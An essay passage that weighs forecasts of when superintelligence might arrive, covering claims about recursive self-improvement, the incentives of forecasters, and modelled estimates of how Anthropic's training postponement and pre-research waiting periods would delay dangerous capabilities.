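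A year ago, better-known researchers had similar doubts. In October 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast published an interview with Andrej Karpathy titled "AGI is still a decade away". The next month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that AI models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Patel agreed with much of this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he argued that if AI companies were close to a system that learns like a person, training models on one checkable skill after another would be pointless, because such a system could learn on the job as a new employee does.

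In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar jobs. But he now expects automated AI research to bring so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field soon afterwards.

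Kokotajlo relies on the same step. He told Erdil that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would "melt away relatively quickly" once research sped up. This is plausible but is the least tested part of the case for 2027, since no AI has yet found a way to learn from as little data as people do.

### What forecasters stand to gain

Company leaders gain from predicting that AI will soon be extremely powerful, though they also see new models before anyone else. 80,000 Hours suggests that progress will probably take longer than they expect, but perhaps only a few years longer.

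Karpf notes that Anthropic boasted of a $30 trillion market for its products while preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that such a company should set the pace of its own industry.

It is less clear which way financial incentives push. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares, which had gone on sale at $83, rose about 8% in early trading on the day the company announced a plan to slow down. Investors who hear a warning that the technology is dangerously powerful also hear that it is powerful. One morning's trading is little evidence of anyone's motives, but it suggests that calling for caution doesn't necessarily cost a company money.

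In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. It said the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The employees probably would not have asked for such tools if this claim were only marketing.

People outside the companies have commitments too. The AI Futures Project wants a pause, and Jurkovic uses his early date to argue for lobbying companies and governments within the next year. Both may want a pause because they expect superintelligence soon, but people who campaign for a cause may also find it harder to change their minds. But an employer doesn't determine a forecast. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, and his median is about eleven years later than the AGI date given by its head, although their milestones differ.

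Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups, polled in August, largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the gap doesn't simply reflect a higher opinion of current models among staff. Staff may expect more because they watch the next models being built, or because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join Anthropic. The survey can't separate these explanations. A Nobel-level discovery would still fall well short of superintelligence.

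### How much a delay would change

Many of the forecasters who give the earliest dates assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI development. Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Anthropic announced in the same essay that it was postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

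Postponing the training run by six weeks will probably change very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. If the new model would have made that research 6% faster, working without it for 42 days loses 42 − 42/1.06, or about 2.4 days of progress. The postponed model will also benefit from whatever the researchers discover while they wait. Dangerous capabilities would arrive the full six weeks later only if all other progress depended on that training run.

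Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
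|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

Lifland estimated the delays to SAR and TED-AI. A wait has more effect than the six-week postponement because it applies to every new model, so starting one late also delays the next. But it has far less effect than a halt, because researchers can keep using the last approved model, which is only slightly worse.

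Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, which he thinks is optimistic, that AI will need six more generations to reach a critical level once rapid self-improvement begins. The six waits would total 84 days, far short of the year or two Amodei had in mind.

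The modelled delays are rough because they all come from the AI Futures Project's work, and its August model badly underestimated the acceleration METR reported in November. They also assume a rapid intelligence explosion. If Erdil is right and progress depends more on computers and large experiments, postponing a big training run could set progress back by more than three days, though the world would also have more time to begin with.

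Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. A forecaster who thinks such an agreement is likely should expect superintelligence well after 2027, even if she agrees with Kokotajlo about how quickly AI could improve.
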